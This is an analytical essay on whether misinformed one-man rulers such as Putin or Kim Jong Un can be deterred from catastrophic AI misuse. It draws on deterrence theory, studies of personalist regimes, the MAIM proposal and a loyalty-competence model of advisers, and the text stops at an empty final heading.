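# Whether misinformed dictators can be deterred from catastrophic AI misuse

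## Deterrence, one-man rule and the question about AI misuse

Deterrence is the attempt to stop someone from acting by shaping what he expects to happen if he does. Governments have relied on it against nuclear attack since the early Cold War. Many people expect it to work as well against catastrophic AI misuse, meaning the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, for example through a pathogen or an attack on critical infrastructure. They reason that the rulers of Russia and North Korea want to stay in power and so will not do something that invites their own destruction. But such a ruler may not know what the consequences would be. If he can dismiss, jail or kill anyone who brings bad news, he may hear mostly good news, and a threat that would frighten a well-informed ruler may have no effect on him.

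Suppose the head of a weapons programme brings such a ruler a plan for an AI-assisted attack on a neighbour's power grid. He says the weapon will work and no one will dare respond, and the generals nod. In fact, the engineers have barely tested the weapon, and the neighbour has an ally able and willing to bring down the regime. Does the ally's threat restrain the ruler?

The promise that no one will respond undoes deterrence by punishment, which works by convincing an actor that retaliation will hurt him more than the act will benefit him. The promise that the weapon will work undoes deterrence by denial, which works by convincing him that the act will not achieve its aim. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2025) treats both as classic approaches. She distinguishes deterring a state from developing a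 future AI capability, which is hard because nobody can yet describe the capability or say when a rival has crossed the line, from deterring a particular use of an existing tool, which she considers more feasible. The ruler in the example already has the weapon, so the open question is whether he uses it.

### Why the ruler's beliefs matter more than the facts

In *Deterrence and Perception* (winter 1982–83), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided the punishment an actor expects into how much he thinks it would hurt and how likely he thinks it is. The real strength of the ally's air force affects the ruler's decision only through his estimate of it. A real threat can therefore fail to deter because of a misperception, which is a false belief about another state's abilities, intentions or likely response, or about one's own strength.

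Deterrence can fail because the threatener misjudges what the target would see as harmful. Theodore Roosevelt warned that he would send troops to Cuba if the factions fighting there raided American property. Both factions thought an American intervention would help them, so both began harassing Americans. But Jervis suspects that deterrence fails more often because the target doubts the threatener will carry out the threat. He concedes that scholars know remarkably little about how leaders judge whether a threat is credible.

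A ruler can correctly expect a response to his actions but be badly wrong about whether it will remove him from power. Japan's leaders were certain in 1941 that the United States would fight if they attacked Pearl Harbor, but many of them expected a limited war, followed by a settlement that left Japan in control of East Asia. Hitler likewise expected Britain and France to fight in September 1939 and then to lose interest once Poland had fallen.

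Bad information can also make a government more timid, as it did Britain's in the 1930s. British officials overestimated the damage that a ton of bombs would do by a factor of 25, and they wrongly believed that Germany had plans and aircraft for levelling cities. So knowing that a ruler is badly informed is not enough to predict that he will be reckless; one also has to know whether he overestimates or underestimates the dangers he faces.

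Few of Jervis's examples involve a lone dictator. British cabinets and American presidents misread their adversaries too. The claim that one-man regimes are especially dangerous therefore requires evidence that their errors are larger than those of other governments, or harder to correct in time.

### How large an error breaks deterrence

Rational deterrence is the theory that an actor refrains when the expected cost of acting, as he sees it, exceeds the expected gain. For a ruler whose chief concern is to stay in power, it comes down to a short condition. Let p be the chance, as he believes it, that the reply to his act ends his rule. Let L be what the loss of power would cost him, and B what he expects to gain from the act. He refrains when

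p × L > B

The numbers that follow are illustrative. Nobody has measured these quantities for any real ruler, and only the ratios between them matter.

If L is 100 and the true value of p is 0.6, a ruler who saw his situation accurately would expect to lose 60 by attacking. If the attack is worth 10 to him, he holds back as long as he puts p above 0.1, so his advisers could understate p almost sixfold and he would still be deterred. If the attack is worth 40, he holds back only while he puts p above 0.4, and deterrence fails once he underestimates p by just over a third.

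A ruler can make an error of that second size without being grossly deluded. The number p combines three beliefs: that the victim will work out who attacked, that someone will respond, and that the response will reach the ruler. If his advisers understate the likelihood of each by only 15 percent, his p falls from 0.6 to about 0.37, which is already too low.

Overestimating the weapon can be as dangerous as underestimating retaliation, because it inflates B, the expected benefit of attacking. Suppose a successful attack would be worth 80 and the true chance of success is one half, so B is 40. A ruler who believes his engineers' promise of certain success puts B at 80. He then attacks even if he correctly puts the expected loss from retaliation at 60.

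L is plausibly very large for the rulers in question. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), studied 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and recorded what happened to their leaders immediately after they lost office. Among rulers who had held power personally, 69 percent faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37 percent in regimes run by a dominant party. A ruler with that much to lose has a strong reason to be careful, provided that being careful keeps him safe.

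### The risk of doing nothing

That proviso requires a second condition. A ruler compares his prospects if he acts with his prospects if he abstains, and a threat restrains him only to the extent that acting makes things worse:

(risk if he acts − risk if he abstains) × L > B

The simpler version is the special case in which abstaining carries no risk. Suppose the dictator still has a 0.6 chance of losing power if he attacks, but believes he has a 0.55 chance of losing it even if he abstains, perhaps because he expects a coup. Attacking then raises his risk by only 0.05 and adds an expected loss of only 5, so he attacks for a gain of 10 even if he has made no mistakes.

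Jervis thinks that states trying to deter others often miss this. They assume the adversary is tempted by gains he could comfortably forgo, when he may expect grave losses if he does nothing. Japan in the autumn of 1941 and China in the autumn of 1950 both knew that acting would lead to some sort of war, but thought their position would erode drastically if they didn't act. American leaders in 1950 did not realize that China feared the United States would attack it after conquering North Korea; they had no such intention and assumed everybody knew it.

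According to Lonergan, a threat must come with reassurance, a believable promise that the adversary will escape punishment if he complies. Without that promise, a large L no longer makes a ruler cautious. If he thinks inaction is the greater danger, the prospect of prison or death pushes him towards the attack. Geddes and colleagues cite several studies in which dictators who feared punishment after losing office were more likely to start wars.

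Bad information can distort this comparison as well. If the true risks are 0.6 when the ruler acts and 0.1 when he abstains, the threat is worth 50, which exceeds his gain of 40, so he refrains. But if his security chief exaggerates foreign plots until the ruler puts the risk of abstaining at 0.25, the threat shrinks to 35 and he attacks, even though he has not underestimated retaliation. An outside government that responded by making its threat louder might well confirm the fear driving him.

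### False beliefs and irrational choices

So far the ruler has chosen rationally, given his beliefs. A ruler who attacks for a gain of 10 because he puts p at 0.05 is reasoning correctly from a false premise, and he stops if someone he trusts corrects it. A ruler who believes p is 0.6, dreads losing power, and still attacks for the same small gain in a fit of rage is acting irrationally, and better intelligence will not stop him.

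Discussions of dictators tend to conflate what a ruler wants with what he believes. Introducing *Why Is Vladimir Putin So Difficult to Deter?*, an essay by the political scientist Rose McDermott (2023), Daniel Byman warns against assuming that a foreign leader is rational, has good information and responds when his country suffers. Any of these assumptions can fail without the others. A ruler who ignores sanctions because they hurt only his subjects may be callous, but he is not confused. In McDermott's account, leaders like Putin resist deterrence partly because narcissism changes what they want, so that they may value status more than territory or money, and partly because sycophants change what they believe.

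Motivated bias means seeing events as one needs or wishes them to be. It differs from information failure, in which accurate information gets lost or distorted before it reaches the ruler. Jervis suspects that Japan's belief in a short, limited war was at least partly motivated. Its leaders found the American demands intolerable and could avoid giving in only if the war was winnable, yet they never seriously examined whether they could win. The reports they received were not the main source of the error, so better ones would have helped less than one might hope.

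Some error would remain even without wishful thinking. In experiments that Jervis cites, people gave ranges they were 90 percent sure contained the right answer, but only about 75 percent of the ranges did. A dictator with honest advisers would still be somewhat overconfident, like everyone else. The argument about misinformed dictators concerns the additional error that arises when advisers are afraid to tell the truth.

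### Which regimes count as personalist

A personalist regime is a dictatorship in which one ruler controls appointments, policy and the security services, and no party or army can restrain him. Geddes and colleagues define it almost the same way, as a regime in which one man, soldier or civilian, has discretion over policy and personnel. They contrast this with dominant-party rule, in which the party can sometimes constrain the leader.

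The political scientist Jessica Weeks makes a similar distinction. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's profile *Jessica Weeks* describes how she divides dictatorships into those led by unchecked "bosses" or "strongmen", juntas with influential officers, and "machines" with influential political elites. Saddam Hussein and Stalin belong to the first group. Such regimes lack what *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) calls an effective domestic audience, meaning insiders who can hold the leader to account for a foreign adventure. The label depends on who can stop the ruler, not on how cruel he is or whether a party exists on paper.

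Saddam's Iraq is a clear case of one-man rule. It had a ruling party, the Ba'ath, but Saddam controlled the intelligence services, used them to find dissenters, and filled high offices with relatives and other loyal associates. The Soviet Union was also under one-man rule during Stalin's time, but the description fits poorly after him. In 1964, Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues secured the support of the secret police and then removed him from office, and nearly all of them kept their own posts. A leader whose colleagues can do that has to listen to them at least some of the time. Soviet decisions after Stalin are therefore weak evidence about one-man rule, though they are a useful comparison.

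North Korea is the disputed case because it has kept all the formal institutions of a communist party-state. Song and Wright, in *The North Korean Autocracy in Comparative Perspective* (2018), scored the regime year by year on ten questions, such as whether the leader personally controls the security apparatus and whether the party's executive committee merely approves his decisions. Kim Il-sung, the founding ruler, controlled senior military promotions from the start and took personal control of the security apparatus in the mid-1950s. By 1968 the party merely approved his decisions. In China, the party had begun to recover its power before Mao died in 1976 and arrested his wife soon after his death, whereas in North Korea Kim's son took over when Kim died in 1994.

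Several datasets instead list the regime as a one-party dictatorship, and Geddes and colleagues code it as a hybrid of party and personal rule. *Saving Socialism* (2026) stresses that North Korea still has Leninist structures and norms, including a vanguard party with a monopoly on power, while noting that hereditary succession was unorthodox among communist states. These descriptions are compatible with the personalist label, because a party can monopolise power over society without having any power over its leader. According to Song and Wright's evidence, the Korean party lost the ability to refuse a Kim decades ago.

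Their data end in 2010, before Kim Jong Un came to power. McDermott treats both him and Putin as personalist leaders. That seems the best reading of each, but for Kim Jong Un it rests partly on continuity with his father and grandfather, who ruled before him. Outsiders can see whom he promotes and purges, but they have very little evidence of what anyone says to him in private.

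## The case that rulers who want to survive are deterred even when misinformed

What Kim Jong Un's generals tell him may not matter much if retaliation for an attack would be so obviously terrible that he could foresee it without good advice. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the classic argument of this kind in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). Responding to fears that new nuclear states would have unstable or reckless rulers, he argued that a ruler needs very little judgment to be deterred by nuclear weapons.

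### Waltz's argument from the size of the loss

Waltz accepts that miscalculation causes wars, but in the wars he has in mind, leaders had to make a difficult estimate and could expect to survive getting it wrong. Germany and France thought their forces evenly matched in 1914, and each still hoped to win. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War with little information because they expected an easy victory. Defeat in a conventional war comes late, if at all, and the losing country usually survives. Waltz therefore thinks conventional threats deter poorly.

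A ruler facing a nuclear threat only has to estimate how many warheads might get through, which is easier than working out who would win a long campaign. Even a large error in that number leaves his decision unchanged. An adviser who predicts the loss of two cities when the true figure is ten has still not given the ruler a reason to attack. The ruler also cannot count on destroying the other side's weapons first. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised that an American strike would destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but it would not guarantee the rest. Waltz thinks a small state could create the same doubt with ten real warheads and ten dummies.

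In terms of the deterrence condition, Waltz claims that the loss far exceeds the gain. If a ruler values the loss at 1,000 and the gain at 10, he holds back as long as he puts the chance of ruinous retaliation above 1 percent. If the true chance is 60 percent, his advisers would have to understate it sixtyfold before he was no longer deterred.

Subordinates could still undermine deterrence by telling the ruler that nobody will retaliate at all, and Waltz is less persuasive about this case. He considers a state that sets off a nuclear weapon anonymously and says its leaders could not be sure of staying unidentified. Even if they had persuaded themselves that the chance of retaliation was low, he asks, who would run the risk? That risk can deter a ruler who has doubts, but it is much less likely to deter one who believes his intelligence chief's flat assurance that nobody can trace the attack.

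An adviser who tells a nuclear-armed dictator that his enemies would never dare to retaliate may be flattering him, but he may also be reasoning much as a game theorist would. *Perfect Deterrence Theory* uses the game of Chicken, in which two states each choose whether to hold back or attack. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. If both attack, each gets 1. A state that expects the other to hold back therefore does better by attacking, so mutual restraint is not an equilibrium. Explaining a long peace with this game requires assuming that states are rational when they are threatened but irrational when they threaten mutual destruction themselves.

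People disagree about how rational Waltz's rulers have to be. *Rationality and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, describes his states as unitary, rational actors. But John Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, points out that Waltz chose to reject the rational-actor assumption in his general theory of international politics, and criticizes the choice for making the theory unsuited to explaining what states actually do. Waltz's argument about nuclear weapons requires only that rulers mind losing their countries, which is a weaker assumption than full rationality. He cites Shai Feldman's view that Arab leaders avoid inordinate risks without any intricate calculation, because they are "sensitive to costs".

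### Why a personal ruler may be easier to deter

Waltz tests his argument on Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya, who were often cited at the time as rulers who could not be trusted with nuclear weapons. Both ranted at foreigners, but Waltz says they became cautious when punishment might have cost them power. Amin quickly stopped goading Britain once it seemed that Britain might send troops. In July 1977 Libya and Egypt raided each other, and Egypt twice bombed a Libyan airbase in force. Qaddafi kept the fighting limited and let other Arab leaders mediate.

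A dictator has more at stake than an elected leader, who can lose a war and retire safely. Geddes and colleagues found that most personal rulers who lose office face exile, prison or death. A dictator who has ruled for twenty years has spent much of that time spotting plots, working out whom to fear, and backing down when he had to. Rulers who were bad at this mostly fell early. So a long-serving dictator might be badly wrong about his harvests or a foreign army's morale and still be a good judge of what could bring him down.

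Amin is an awkward example, though. In October 1978 his army invaded Tanzania, and by the following April, two years before Waltz's paper appeared, Tanzanian troops and Ugandan exiles had driven him out of his capital. He had read the British threat correctly but missed the Tanzanian one. Waltz could fairly reply that his claim is about nuclear weapons and that Tanzania had only conventional forces, but he would be conceding that a strong wish to survive is enough only if the threat is also very plain. Dictators also get most of their practice with domestic rivals, whom they know and can watch. They get few chances to learn how foreign governments react, and one bad mistake may end their careers.

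There is also a limit to how much a larger nuclear reply adds to deterrence. If a ruler cares only about himself and would fall either way, losing ten cities is no worse for him than losing one. The extra destruction matters because it makes it harder for him to imagine surviving in power. Waltz says that rulers want a country they can continue to rule, and he notes that more than a quarter of Egypt's people lived in four cities, and more than a quarter of Syria's in three.

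According to *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review in The National Interest, Waltz later said of Iraq what he had said of Libya, that it would be more cautious with nuclear weapons than without them. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, he adds the example of India and Pakistan, which had fought three wars before their nuclear tests of 1998. He credits the tests with a prolonged peace, though he concedes that bloodshed over Kashmir continued for a time. India is a democracy, so the example is weak evidence about dictators. Stalin, Mao, Putin and the last two Kims have all had nuclear weapons under something close to one-man rule, and none of them has used one in war, which is encouraging, although the sample is tiny.

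### What failures of deterrence can show

The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein drew a much gloomier conclusion from historical crises. Lebow calls deterrence "by its very nature a seriously flawed strategy". In their account, leaders often defy a threat because they are in trouble at home or see their country's position weakening, rather than because they see an easy opportunity. Leaders who feel they must act then find reasons to discount evidence that the threat is serious, a pattern called motivated bias.

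Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, replied that case studies of crises do not show that rational deterrence theory has failed. They admired the studies as history and thought such work essential to building and testing theories, but one of their main objections was to how researchers chose the cases. A crisis occurs when someone has already challenged a threat or come close to doing so. When a threat works so well that the ruler never orders the attack, there is no crisis to study.

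Suppose, for illustration, that 100 rulers could attack a protected neighbour. Ninety do nothing, ten start a crisis, and six of those ten go on to war. A historian who studied only the ten crises would report that deterrence failed 60 percent of the time, even though just 6 percent of the rulers went to war.

James Fearon (2002) showed that the distortion goes further, because rulers choose whether to start a crisis. The more committed the defender looks beforehand, the more determined a ruler has to be to start one. A ruler who challenges an obviously committed defender is therefore unusually determined, and another threat during the crisis will probably not stop him. Within a sample of crises, threats thus tend to fail where they are relatively most credible. Fearon derives this from rational choice, so leaders who perceive threats accurately can produce a pattern that looks like a failure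 to notice them.

These arguments show that studies of crises exaggerate the failure rate, but they don't establish the true rate. The ninety quiet rulers count as successes only if they wanted to attack. If eighty of them never did, twenty rulers were tempted in all, and six of those went to war, which is a failure rate of 30 percent. Nobody has such figures for real rulers, because a ruler who abandons a plan seldom leaves a record of why. Achen and Snidal were also defending a general theory, which can hold despite a few exceptions, but even a few exceptions matter to someone worried about an engineered pandemic.

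The objection about domestic pressure therefore still partly holds. Lebow and Stein's poor sampling means they cannot show how often leaders under pressure ignore threats, but it does not show that leaders never do. Defenders of rational deterrence can better reply that a ruler in trouble may see the threat clearly and gamble anyway, because holding back would also hurt him. Egypt's attack on Israel in October 1973 fits this reply quite well. Waltz cites it as an attack made for political reasons, without expecting a military victory. When he wrote, most authorities assumed that Israel had nuclear weapons or could quickly assemble them. He stresses that Arabs and Israelis limited their wars, so Egypt's decision can be both a failure of deterrence and a sign that a leader under pressure still respected the largest threat he faced.

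*A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence* falls between the two camps. It keeps the usual account of incentives but replaces rational choice with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. On this view, a ruler who sees his position weakening accepts odds he would refuse if he were secure. He still responds to threats, but it takes a larger one to deter him.

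### Rival superpowers and rogue actors

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, adapt nuclear deterrence to AI. Under their central idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tries to build AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else must expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with spying and covert tampering, then move to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, strikes on data centres. MAIM is meant to deter AI superpowers from seeking dominance, and it does not address whether a ruler would release a pathogen or shut down a neighbour's power grid.

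For such misuse they rely mainly on limiting access. They write that mutual sabotage constrains the intent of superpowers, but that rogue actors are less predictable, so states must limit what those actors can do. By rogue actors they mostly mean terrorists. But they also warn that clear threats will deter little if "rogue regimes or extremist factions" acquire large stocks of AI chips, and they say that MAIM requires keeping destabilizing AI capabilities in the hands of rational actors. They don't list the rogue regimes, but they use North Korea's cyber theft as their example of rogue-state tactics, so they presumably include Kim's government. Citing the paper as evidence that AI deterrence would restrain North Korea therefore roughly reverses its argument.

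*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, describes Russia as a country with a weak AI programme that might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. The worry in that passage is what Russia would do to stop a rival's AI, rather than what it would do with its own.

Hendrycks and Khoja also consider it unhelpful to criticise MAIM for not meeting the assumptions of nuclear deterrence, including rationality. This is in tension with the earlier insistence on rational actors. Their best defence is that MAIM works by pre-emption. A rival disables the project when it looks dangerous, so even a ruler who never understood the warning loses his data centre. That would get round the problem of bad information, provided that someone finds the project in time, but it does so by physically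 stopping him, whatever he believes.

MAIM also doesn't threaten a loss larger than the prize, as Waltz's argument requires. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals could escalate, and that a state that expected a robust response would not risk everything for dominance. This answer again depends on the ruler expecting such a response.

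Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-assisted cyberattacks may be harder to trace, which could tempt an adversary who believes his victim will never identify him. Waltz had argued that rulers in a nuclear world could rely little on anonymity, since a state like Libya would have to fear punishment even for someone else's anonymous attack. But a ruler who expects to be blamed whatever he does has less reason to hold back.

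### Other reasons for restraint

Hendrycks and Khoja offer one piece of evidence about the use of a weapon. They say that American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and that no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. Fear of retaliation would explain this, but rivals may also have lacked the means or seen nothing to gain outside a major war. The nuclear record also has more than one possible explanation. The political scientist John Mueller argued in the journal *International Security* that the long peace after 1945 had causes other than nuclear weapons, such as the memory of the Second World War, which would have made the superpowers wary of another big war anyway.

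Biological weapons are the clearest case in which states have shown restraint but something other than deterrence may explain it. In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (*Frontiers in Political Science*, 2025), Cross and Carus reject the idea that advances in biology and AI will by themselves drive states to adopt such weapons. They count only about two dozen countries that have had organized programmes since the start of the twentieth century, with at most ten at once, in the late 1970s. The life sciences have advanced enormously since then, but the number of programmes has not risen to match. The US government says that Russia and North Korea now have offensive programmes. Only Japan has used biological weapons on a large scale, against China during the Second World War.

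These counts are somewhat uncertain because the programmes are so secret. American intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. But large-scale use would be harder to hide than a laboratory, so the near-absence of biological warfare is stronger evidence than the number of programmes.

Cross and Carus explain it mainly by the weapons' poor military value, which they think matters more than any moral taboo. They conclude that releasing a pandemic agent, the extreme case, would serve no state's interest because nobody can control where it spreads. This is self-deterrence, meaning restraint because the act would directly harm the actor, even if nobody retaliates. It is somewhat reassuring about misinformed dictators, because a ruler can fear a plague reaching his own capital without believing any foreign threat. It is less reassuring about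 smaller attacks, such as assassinations, sabotage and damage to crops or livestock, where the attacker can deny involvement. Cross and Carus expect these to be the likelier uses, and they cite Russia's use of poison against opponents of the regime.

Their history also describes how influential scientists pushed several governments into biological weapons programmes with only a vague idea of what the weapons would be good for. In Nazi Germany, the SS pursued offensive biological weapons against Hitler's explicit orders, so even a ruler who wants to hold back may not control everyone under him. A ruler who holds back because he thinks a weapon is useless or uncontrollable is relying on what his experts tell him. Cross and Carus regard AI's effect on the biological threat as untested and unproven. But if a weapons chief told his ruler that AI had produced a pathogen that would spare their own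 population, the ruler could lose his reason for restraint even if the claim was false.

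## The case that fear and flattery corrupt a ruler's judgment of risk

A weapons chief can get away with a false claim of that kind only if nobody corrects him. In a cabinet or a party committee, a rival with his own experts would probably want to correct him, but under one-man rule, the people who know better often have good reasons to keep quiet.

### How a warning gets lost

Suppose an engineer in the weapons programme thinks the pathogen would spread back across the border. The ruler jailed the last official who predicted a failure, so the engineer tones down his report. His director, who will have to defend the report before a minister, tones it down again. Nobody has to lie outright, and good news reaches the ruler unchanged. If a warning must go through four officials, and each has a 70 percent chance of passing it on, it reaches the ruler only about a quarter of the time.

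The ruler's advisers may not notice when information is missing, because he chose them for their loyalty and few of them could question an engineer closely. When he asks whether they support the plan, ministers who think it is mad but fear for their families say yes along with those who think it is sound. He could invite criticism, but after jailing a critic he would struggle to convince anyone he meant it.

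Elected leaders shut out critics too. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026) recounts how Jimmy Carter, while planning the 1980 mission to rescue American hostages in Iran, grew frustrated with the objections of his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, and held the decisive meetings when Vance was away. But Vance could object without fearing for his life, and Carter knew that he objected. A dictator's advisers may be too afraid to object, so he may not know that any of them disagree.

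### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe (2001) uses the term "dictator's dilemma" for a ruler's uncertainty about how much support he has. The more his subjects fear him, the less willing they are to say anything that might displease him, and the less he knows about what they think. Wintrobe concludes that a dictator has more reason to be afraid as his power grows.

*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses Nicolae Ceauşescu of Romania as its example. Tens of thousands of people cheered him in Bucharest's Palace Square in 1968. When he spoke there again in late 1989, the crowd jeered, and he was dead within four days. Film of the speech shows his shock at the jeering.

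In Gehlbach and colleagues' model of the dilemma, the public always praises a popular ruler and often praises an unpopular one too, more often the more repressive his regime is. Suppose, for illustration, that a ruler initially thinks he has an even chance of being popular. If only 10 percent of unpopular rulers in similar regimes receive praise, then receiving it should raise his estimate to 91 percent. If 80 percent of them do, it should raise his estimate only to 56 percent, so he learns almost nothing.

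The ruler must then decide whether to mobilise his security forces. He wastes effort if he mobilises when there is no threat, and he may lose power if he fails to mobilise when there is one. In the most repressive regimes, praise means little and mobilising takes little effort, so the ruler mobilises every time. The rulers who gamble that praise is sincere, and sometimes lose as Ceauşescu did, are those who run moderately repressive regimes and whose popularity was doubtful to begin with. In this model, then, rulers overreact when their subjects are most afraid, and complacency appears at more moderate levels of fear.

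The dilemma also concerns opinion at home. A foreign government that wants to deter a dictator has no reason to hide its hostility and can threaten him in public. He still depends on his own officials to tell him whether it has the means and the will to follow through, so their filtering matters there. But the ruler Wintrobe describes knows that people flatter him. In *Selectorate's information and dictator's accountability*, Gilli and Li (2021) summarise the argument that a ruler's backers exaggerate good news and suppress bad news, and that he expects this and stops trusting what they tell him. His distrust leaves him ignorant but doesn't make him overconfident.

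### McDermott's three reasons

McDermott gives three reasons why personalist rulers are hard to deter. First, no court or parliament can stop them, and because they often worry more about a coup than a foreign attack, they value loyalty over competence in their advisers. Corruption then spreads and expertise becomes scarce. Second, an unrestrained ruler can indulge his own personality, especially any narcissism, and do what he thinks best for himself even if it harms the country. Third, such rulers learn badly because sycophants endorse their opinions and give them a distorted sense of their own skill and knowledge.

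Her later article compares leaders to weather forecasters to explain why leaders have trouble learning from experience. Forecasters predict rain well because they do it constantly and soon find out whether they were right. They do worse with hurricanes, which are rarer. A ruler decides on a major attack only a few times in his life, in different circumstances each time, and he can dismiss a failure as a special case. Any head of government faces these difficulties, but a dictator also often hears about a failure from the people who caused it.

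McDermott's three reasons support different conclusions. Weak constraints mean that nobody can stop a ruler who has made a mistake, but on their own they don't explain why he made it. Narcissism might help deterrence, since a ruler who cares only about himself should take threats to his own life seriously. McDermott's counterexample is a narcissistic leader with a painful terminal illness, who might not mind if everyone else died with him. He would be hard to deter because he has little left to lose, and accurate reports would not change that. The case that rulers are misinformed rests mainly on their poor learning and their preference for loyal advisers.

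McDermott concedes that the usual assumption, that leaders are rational and want to stay alive, may be right most of the time. NSI's *Putin and the Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), a summary of a talk in which she took part, reports that the speakers did not believe Putin would use a nuclear weapon but wanted Western governments to prepare in case he did.

Incompetence can also stop a ruler from acquiring a weapon. McDermott (2023), in *Psychology, Leaders and New Deterrence Dilemmas*, describes a "personalist paradox" that she takes from the political scientists Vipin Narang and Scott Sagan. Personalist rulers are more likely than others to want nuclear weapons and to be able to start a programme, because few people at home can object, but they are less likely to finish one because their weak bureaucracies struggle with large industrial projects.

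### Why a rational ruler would choose weak advisers

A ruler may surround himself with mediocre advisers even if he is neither vain nor paranoid. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models this as a loyalty-competence trade-off in which everyone is rational. The ruler chooses between able advisers, who may betray him, and weak ones, who are safer but judge worse. Despite the title, Egorov and Sonin describe the model as a theory of regimes prone to large policy mistakes, not a theory of war.

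The model runs over many periods. In each period a rival may challenge the ruler, who is vulnerable with probability q. A vulnerable ruler falls if he chooses a risky policy and survives if he chooses a safe one, but the safe policy lowers his payoff by C. If he is not vulnerable, he survives either way. He can't tell whether he is vulnerable, so he appoints an adviser, who sees a sign of either danger or safety. The sign is correct with probability θ (theta), the adviser's accuracy. At θ = 1/2 the adviser is only guessing, and at θ = 1 he is never wrong. The ruler chooses θ when he appoints the adviser.

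An adviser who sees a sign of danger can report it or tell the ruler that all is well. If he reports it, the ruler plays safe and survives, and the adviser collects his wage, w. If he lies and the ruler is vulnerable, the rival takes power and pays him a reward, R. If he lies and the sign was wrong, the ruler survives, discovers the lie and inflicts a punishment, π. R depends on how close the adviser is to the opposition. The adviser knows his own R, but the ruler knows only its distribution, F, where F(x) is the probability that R is at most x.

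The adviser therefore has to ask how far he can trust the sign. By Bayes's rule, the chance that a sign of danger is correct is qθ / [qθ + (1 − q)(1 − θ)]. Weighing the reward and the punishment by the chances of each, he stays loyal as long as R is at most

R* = w + [(1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)] × (w + π)

The fraction in square brackets is the ratio of false alarms to true ones. This ratio shrinks as the adviser becomes more accurate, so a smaller reward is enough to bribe him. For a perfect adviser it is zero, and the punishment drops out of the formula because he knows that the ruler will not survive to punish him.

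The ruler's chance of falling when a rival challenges him is

p(θ) = qθ(1 − F(R*)) + q(1 − θ)

This p(θ) is his actual chance of falling, whereas the p in the deterrence condition was his belief about it. Both terms cover cases in which he is vulnerable, but in the first his adviser sees it and lies, and in the second his adviser honestly misses it.

Suppose q is 0.3, w is 1, π is 2, and R follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2, so that small rewards are common and large ones rare. The ruler then has an 18.2 percent chance of falling with a perfect adviser and a 12.1 percent chance with an adviser of accuracy 0.80. The perfect adviser betrays him for any reward above 1. When the weaker adviser sees a sign of danger, he is only 63 percent sure that it is correct, so he betrays the ruler only for a reward above 2.75.

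The second column of the table gives the chance that an adviser who sees danger hides it. The other percentages are the ruler's chances each time a rival challenges him.

| Adviser's accuracy (θ) | Adviser hides a danger he sees | Ruler falls because of a lie | Ruler falls because of an honest miss | Ruler falls, total | Ruler plays safe needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 60.7% | 18.2% | 0% | 18.2% | 0% |
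| 0.90 | 41.1% | 11.1% | 3.0% | 14.1% | 4.1% |
| 0.85 | 32.7% | 8.3% | 4.5% | 12.8% | 7.1% |
| 0.80 | 25.3% | 6.1% | 6.0% | 12.1% | 10.5% |
| 0.70 | 13.5% | 2.8% | 9.0% | 11.8% | 18.2% |

The ruler doesn't simply pick the adviser who gives him the lowest chance of falling, because weak advisers raise more false alarms and each one costs him C. Let U be the value to him of winning the struggle for power and V the value of losing it. Egorov and Sonin call the difference, U − V, the stakes. He chooses θ to minimise

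p(θ) × (U − V) + r(θ) × C

where r(θ) = [qθ + (1 − q)(1 − θ)] × F(R*) is the chance that he ends up playing safe. If the safe policy costs 28 percent of the stakes, the best accuracy, choosing in steps of 0.05, is 0.85. If the stakes grow until the same policy costs only 18 percent of them, the best accuracy falls to 0.80.

### How repression raises the stakes

A ruler who has executed earlier rivals has much more to lose if he is overthrown. Executing a defeated rival makes him somewhat safer, since a new challenger may not appear for a while, but it also gives him a reputation for killing rivals. If he later falls, his successor has good reason to kill him before he can return to power and do the same again. Egorov and Sonin show that such a ruler will always be executed once he falls, provided that rivals are unlikely to die naturally, which would make execution unnecessary. With his life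 at stake, he chooses a more loyal and less accurate adviser.

A ruler who has never executed anyone may hope to be spared if he is overthrown, and even to return to power. Of Mexico's 54 leaders in the nineteenth century, 17 held the office more than once. Deng Xiaoping in China also came back after being purged. Such a ruler can risk appointing a clever adviser. But this peaceful arrangement is fragile, because if everyone expects to be killed whatever he does, nobody gains by showing mercy. Egorov and Sonin find that their model always has an equilibrium in which every winner executes the loser, while the peaceful equilibrium exists only under some conditions.

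They also consider a ruler with two advisers. Each is less sure than a lone adviser would be that a betrayal will succeed, so each demands a larger reward for it. The ruler can therefore appoint abler people, though higher stakes still lead him to choose less able ones.

In Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023), Egorov applies the argument to long-serving rulers. He thinks Putin's early economic policies were fairly sound and his later decisions worse, and that China avoided much of this decline while its presidents served only a decade each. If he is right, an outside government should worry more about a long-serving dictator with many victims than about a new one, even if the long-serving one once made good decisions.

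### Needless caution and needless risk

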